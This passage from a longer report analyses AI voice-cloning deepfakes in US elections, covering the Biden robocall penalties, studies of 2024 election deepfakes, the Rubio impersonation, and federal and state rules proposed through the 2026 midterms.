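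Lingo's settlement concerned the signatures on the calls. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) pointed out that the FCC had not accused either Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA. The calls also went out 18 days before the FCC released its ruling interpreting that law, although the timing alone might not have protected Kramer, because the law was already in force.

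Bond's May story distinguished the two laws, attributing the proposed fine to the spoofed number and mentioning the February ruling in a separate sentence. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* confused the laws, reporting that the FCC had voted in February to apply the caller ID law to deepfakes. The mistake was easy to make because Rosenworcel's statement listed the ruling first among the agency's responses to the call and the fine last.

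The judgment for the voters rested partly on the TCPA, which accounts for $4,500 of the $22,500 that Kramer owes them. The plaintiffs hardly needed the ruling for that part, because the call played a recording and the TCPA covers a "prerecorded" voice whether a person or a computer produced it. A better test of the ruling would be a call in which an AI agent composes its replies live.

### The wave that did not come

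In Bond's December 2024 review, Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, described the nightmare scenario as a bombshell recording released just before or after election day. After the New Hampshire call, that didn't happen on the scale people had feared. In many countries, the most visible use of AI was in memes and videos that nobody tried to pass off as real. In Indonesia, a political party used AI to show Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. An artist in India told NPR that he and others stuck to memes because they feared legal trouble from angry candidates.

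Farid thought that AI fakes had affected people's thinking, though he didn't think they had changed the outcome of the US election. He spoke of "death by a thousand cuts" and of a polluted supply of information in which "people just started to give up". Zeve Sanderson, the New York University researcher, thought that the memes were meant to flatter one candidate or smear another, not to change minds, and noted that older editing software could do the same job with more effort. These are experts' impressions. Farid's claim about people's thinking is plausible but hard to test, and Bond reported his caution that nobody can easily link the known fakes to votes.

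In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged whether the maker had meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

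They made the same argument about the Biden call. Because it was a fixed recording, they said, Kramer could have hired an impersonator about as easily. They also doubted its effect, which depended on people believing that the president had called to tell them not to vote.

The argument about cost is fairly convincing for Biden, because plenty of performers can imitate him, although few of them would have delivered two versions in 76 minutes. It is much less convincing for private people, because a scammer can't hire a professional impersonator of somebody's grandchild. Cloning makes the most difference in these cases. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that scams are a different problem and put them outside the scope of the essay. Without the four scams in the database, 39 of 74 cases, just over half, were not deceptive.

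The study has other limits. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had earlier predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, judged intent themselves. Their harmless half includes chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, which is harmful even though it isn't deception. The database could also include only cases that somebody had noticed. They acknowledge that it may have gaps and mention another list, with 133 entries, that covers a longer period, but both could miss a cloned voice that reached a few hundred landlines and fooled everyone.

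### Rubio, fraud and the midterms

In 2025 someone used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, an NPR republication of an Associated Press report, says the impostor sent messages by text, voicemail and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". In May, the Wall Street Journal had reported that prominent people received calls in a voice that sounded like White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and may also have been AI-generated. The FBI had warned that spring of a campaign to impersonate senior officials with texts and AI voice messages.

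The robocall went to 9,581 numbers, while the impostor chose a handful of people and wanted something from them, perhaps information or access. Rules for phone companies offer little protection on Signal, because its messages travel over the internet. Lingo's checks on its customers would not have affected these messages.

Official loss figures give only an upper limit on fraud with cloned voices. The $3.5 billion cited in the complaint about Speechify, for instance, covers losses to impostors of every kind. Even a careful count would miss cases, because a victim who believed the voice may never learn that software produced it. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the Associated Press that he had seen more deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and business leaders as the technology improved, but his observation concerns public figures and doesn't measure fraud.

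For the 2026 midterms, the clearest evidence is about what campaigns wanted permission to do. In August, the Club for Growth requested an exemption from the consent rule. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that the exemption would let campaigns put out lies in an opponent's voice. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), citing Reuters, reported six days before the vote that the FCC had "zero plans" to act on the request. The petition shows demand for AI voices in ordinary campaigning, but it is not evidence that anyone repeated Kramer's trick.

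## What other federal rules were proposed, and what became of them?

Bond wrote two stories about lawmakers' attempts to keep up with deepfakes. The first, *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast and policymakers can't keep up* (MPR News, April 2023), begins with a Republican National Committee ad that used fake images to imagine a second Biden term, with a small label reading "Built with AI imagery". The experts Bond interviewed wanted a mix of law, technical measures and media literacy, since each had obvious gaps. For instance, detection software misses some fakes, and freely available models may not watermark what they produce. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at WilmerHale, expected new laws mainly in high-risk areas such as deepfake pornography and fakes of candidates. Ten states already banned some deepfakes, mostly pornographic ones.

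State lawmakers were much busier by the time of Bond's second story, on 8 February 2024. In the version on Michigan Public's site, she reported that Public Citizen had counted bills on election deepfakes in 27 states in six weeks. Many would require labels, while others would ban deepfakes for a period such as 60 or 90 days before an election. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Bond that the First Amendment generally doesn't let governments prohibit lying "for its own sake", so they need rules tailored to particular problems.

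Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, called the new laws a good start but said they would not stop determined bad actors. He imagined an AI voice phoning voters one at a time, in several languages, to give each a false polling place. Lawson is probably right that laws won't stop the people who plan such calls, but they can reach the companies that carry the calls, as Lingo's settlement showed.

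Most of the federal proposals came after Bond's stories listed earlier, and none of those stories is mainly about them. Bond's February story mentions bills in Congress only in passing. Few of the proposals seem to have got far. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), updated on 20 October, says that no single US law covers deepfakes and that federal rules cover AI robocalls and intimate images. The law on intimate images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, does not cover voices.

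### Labels for AI calls

In August 2024 the FCC issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on AI-generated calls and texts. Such a notice publishes a draft rule for comment and is not binding. Under the draft, callers asking for consent would have to say that it covered AI-generated calls, and they would have to disclose at the start of each such call that it used AI. The draft would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls.

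The vote was 5–0, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024). Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* adds that Commissioner Simington had reservations about the part where the agency asked about technology that monitors phone calls as they happen.

Under this rule, the dental clinics that used the actor's cloned voice would have had to tell people that the voice was AI-generated, which the February ruling does not require. The American Association of Political Consultants (2024) opposed the plan, saying it was too broad and did not address the real problem, deceptive calls. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024) quotes the group's warning that a voter "may have already hung up" by the time the disclosure ends.

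That warning is a bit overstated, because "this call uses AI" takes about two seconds to say. The complaint about breadth is stronger, because the draft definition covered texts as well as voices. A campaign that used a chatbot to write an honest reminder to vote might have needed the same label as one that cloned a president's voice. A label also does little to stop someone like Steve Kramer, who would have left it out, although the omission would have given the FCC another violation to charge.

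Consumer groups wanted the FCC to focus on the calls most likely to confuse people, while industry commenters saw no need for new rules yet. The two sides were still arguing in November 2024, two months before Brendan Carr became chairman. The Dispute Index's October 2026 account of the current rules on calls describes the consent requirement but no duty to disclose AI, which suggests the FCC never finished the rule.

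### Labels for political ads

The FCC's other proposal, from July 2024, covered political ads on radio and television, including cable and satellite. Stations would have had to ask advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, say so on air and in their public files. The rule would have applied to ads about issues as well as candidates, and would not have banned any ads.

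The commissioners split 3–2 along party lines. Carr, who was then in the minority, called the plan unlawful and objected to changing the rules for political speech so close to an election. He also pointed out that the FCC could not require the same labels online. A voter might therefore see an ad labeled on television but unlabeled on a phone, and wrongly conclude that the phone version contained no AI.

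The Institute for Free Speech (2024) argued that the Communications Act, which gives the FCC its powers, has no provision on AI-generated content and forbids broadcasters to remove a candidate's ad even if it is false. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and said that AI could help campaigns with little money.

The point about removing ads is weak, because a station that labels an ad still broadcasts it. The point about authority is more serious, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in June 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The label would also have given voters very little information, because an ad with an AI-generated sunset could have carried the same announcement as one with an opponent's cloned voice.

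The FCC did not adopt the rule before the 2024 election. Of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal, only Anna Gomez remained in 2026, and Carr controlled the agenda. The rule has very little chance of being adopted while he remains in charge.

### The Federal Election Commission's refusal

In 2023, Public Citizen had petitioned a different agency, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The FEC already enforces a ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which prohibits candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. Public Citizen wanted a rule confirming that this ban covered "deliberately false AI-generated content", in the words of the petition quoted by Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024. It was particularly worried that a fake video could spread just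 before election day, when voters would have no way to check it.

The FEC's commissioners first split 3–3 on whether to consider the proposed rule, which Public Citizen called a "shocking failure". After a second petition, they voted unanimously in August 2023 to advance it, according to Issue One's *Testimonies & comments*. In September 2024 they refused to write a rule. Common Dreams' *FEC Inaction Betrays Its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable* reports that Public Citizen's co-president Lisa Gilbert called the refusal "spineless and shameful" but acknowledged that the agency had reaffirmed that the law applies to fraud in any medium.

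The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes the Institute for Free Speech's objection, which used the example of a fake picture of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the public health official. To find the picture intentionally damaging, the FEC would have to know how Republican primary voters felt about Fauci, and the institute doubted that such a judgment would survive in court. It also feared that officials would confuse parody with misrepresentation.

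Public Citizen probably lost less than its reaction suggests, because the FEC had conceded the main point, that using AI is no defence. The bigger weakness is that the law's ban binds only candidates and people acting for them, so it normally wouldn't cover an independent group or a private citizen. A new rule could not have changed that. To use the ban against Kramer, the FEC would have had to prove that he was acting as an agent of Dean Phillips, the candidate he had worked for. The FEC also lost its quorum in spring 2025 and can't make rules without one.

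### A ban on impersonating individuals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed the rule that most directly addressed the family-emergency scams Bond described in 2023. On 15 February 2024, a week after the FCC's ruling, the FTC finalized a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies and proposed extending it to cover impersonating individuals. The extension would make it easier for the agency to seek penalties and recover victims' money in federal court.

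Unlike the TCPA, the proposal was not limited to phone calls, so it could have covered a cloned voice in a WhatsApp message. It would also have made companies liable for supplying goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use them for unlawful impersonation. A voice-cloning company with millions of users could fairly object that it can't predict what each of them will do, though this is less convincing if its only safeguard is a checkbox that watchdogs have repeatedly shown doesn't work.

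The extension was still a proposal when Lina Khan, the chair who had championed it, left in January 2025. The Dispute Index's summary does not mention it, though a summary about deepfakes might leave out a general rule on fraud. Impersonating a relative to get money is already illegal, so the main losses without the extension are a quicker route to refunds and a clear duty on suppliers.

### Bills on voice replicas

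In the April 2023 story, Bond reported that Universal Music Group had invoked copyright to remove the fake Drake and The Weeknd song. Copyright protects recordings and compositions, but not the sound of a voice. State laws on the commercial use of someone's identity give voices some protection, and Tennessee explicitly extended its law to AI voice clones in 2024.

The main federal bill is the NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties introduced in July 2024 and again, with changes, in April 2025. It would give everyone a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People could sue those who made or published a replica without permission, and online platforms would have to take such replicas down when notified. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and parody. Record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and OpenAI support it. The Electronic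 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it, partly because platforms might remove lawful parodies to avoid being sued.

The dental clinics' actor would benefit most from such a law, because the TCPA protects only the people who receive the calls. A grandchild whose voice a scammer had cloned would gain the same right, but would still have to find the scammer. The No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill from January 2024, was similar but defined the protected likenesses more loosely, and critics thought it could apply to ordinary satire.

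Senator Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Judging by The Dispute Index's summary, none of the three bills had become law by October 2026.

### The Harris parody and the California law

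In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad that used a clone of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk left out the label when he shared it with his enormous following on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and in September he signed a law, AB 2839.

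The law banned materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election if it was likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning and the person spreading it acted with malice. It allowed parody only with a label, which in a video had to be at least as large as any other text. Kohls, who sued the same day, said a label of that size would fill his whole screen.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, writing that it acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only messages. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

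The free-speech objection is therefore strong against laws that let courts punish political content for being false and damaging. The Harris video is a good example, because few viewers would think a candidate had really called herself a diversity hire, and insulting politicians is a large part of political speech. The objection is much weaker against a narrow ban on lies about how, when or where to vote. Bond noted in February 2024 that deceiving voters this way was already illegal under federal law. The objection is weaker still against the TCPA, which requires callers to get permission whatever the message says.

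State lawmakers have continued to legislate anyway. Token Runner, using Public Citizen's tracker, counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws in force in October 2026, excluding Hawaii's, which a court had struck down, and an expired one in Massachusetts. Only Louisiana's law explicitly mentions phone calls. It requires an AI call in a public figure's voice to disclose at the start that it uses AI. This resembles the FCC's 2024 proposal but covers only the calls most likely to mislead, and it looks easier to defend than California's ban.

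The FCC may still try to override such laws. In late 2025 it asked for comments on preempting state AI regulation, as part of an inquiry about building telecommunications networks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups replied that Congress had never given the FCC that power, according to EPIC (2026).

### Club for Growth's request

The most recent proposal would loosen the rules. On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on the midterms, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in noncommercial political calls to cellphones without the recipients' consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) shows that the request covered callers in general, not just Club for Growth, and expressly included AI-generated voices.

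The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to such calls to landlines. Each caller could make no more than three calls to a number in 30 days and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient, a condition Congress set for any exemption of this kind.

Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that Club for Growth said AI calls would help campaigns reach more voters, including in more languages, and make polls more accurate. The language benefit is real, since a small campaign may not be able to hire callers who speak Vietnamese or Tagalog. The polling claim is weaker, because accuracy depends on who agrees to answer, and people willing to talk to a machine may not be typical voters.

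The group's president, David McIntosh, also made a free-speech argument. The FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, and McIntosh told the Associated Press that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a delivery update, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

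The comparison is clever, but people who get a delivery update are usually waiting for a package. The Supreme Court also considered political robocalls in 2020, in a challenge to the cellphone ban by the American Association of Political Consultants. The justices kept the ban but struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts because it favoured some speech over other speech. An exception for political calls could be challenged on the same grounds. So might the existing exceptions, which gives McIntosh's complaint about unequal treatment some force.

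Shepardson (2026) reported in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* that Club for Growth rejected the word "robocalls" because a human starts each call before an AI agent conducts the interview. But its petition asked for permission to use any artificial or prerecorded voice, with or without a human at the start. The group would have little need for an exemption if a human greeting were enough to avoid the TCPA, as some callers might argue after the Howard decision.

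Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Consumer groups argued that the proposed limits would not protect anyone. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, noted that the cap of three calls applies to each caller separately. If 20 campaigns and committees each made three calls, one voter could get 60 in a month. Rouzer also objected that callers would have 10 days to honour a request to stop, so a voter who opted out on 25 October might still get calls until the election on 3 November. The delay is a smaller problem because the cap would still apply, so a group that had already called once could call only twice more.

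Some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that the exemption could weaken a major deterrent. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls falsely warning people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The FCC later fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. It had to prove only that they had called cellphones without consent, not that the message was false. Under the exemption, they might have avoided that charge by offering an opt-out and keeping to three calls.

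Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center warned that an AI system talking live with voters could make false promises about a candidate or give incomplete information. Harper added that voters might not know what happened to the data an AI agent collected from them. Lawson had worried in February 2024 about AI voices talking to voters one at a time. That worry had since become part of a debate over what ordinary campaigns should be allowed to do.

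The FCC took comments until 19 October and said that day it had no plans to act. Token Runner found no order in the agency's files on 28 October, and EPIC was still publicizing its opposition two days later. There were no reports of a decision in November, so the consent requirement apparently still applied during the midterms. The FCC has not formally rejected the petition and could still grant it before the 2028 presidential election.
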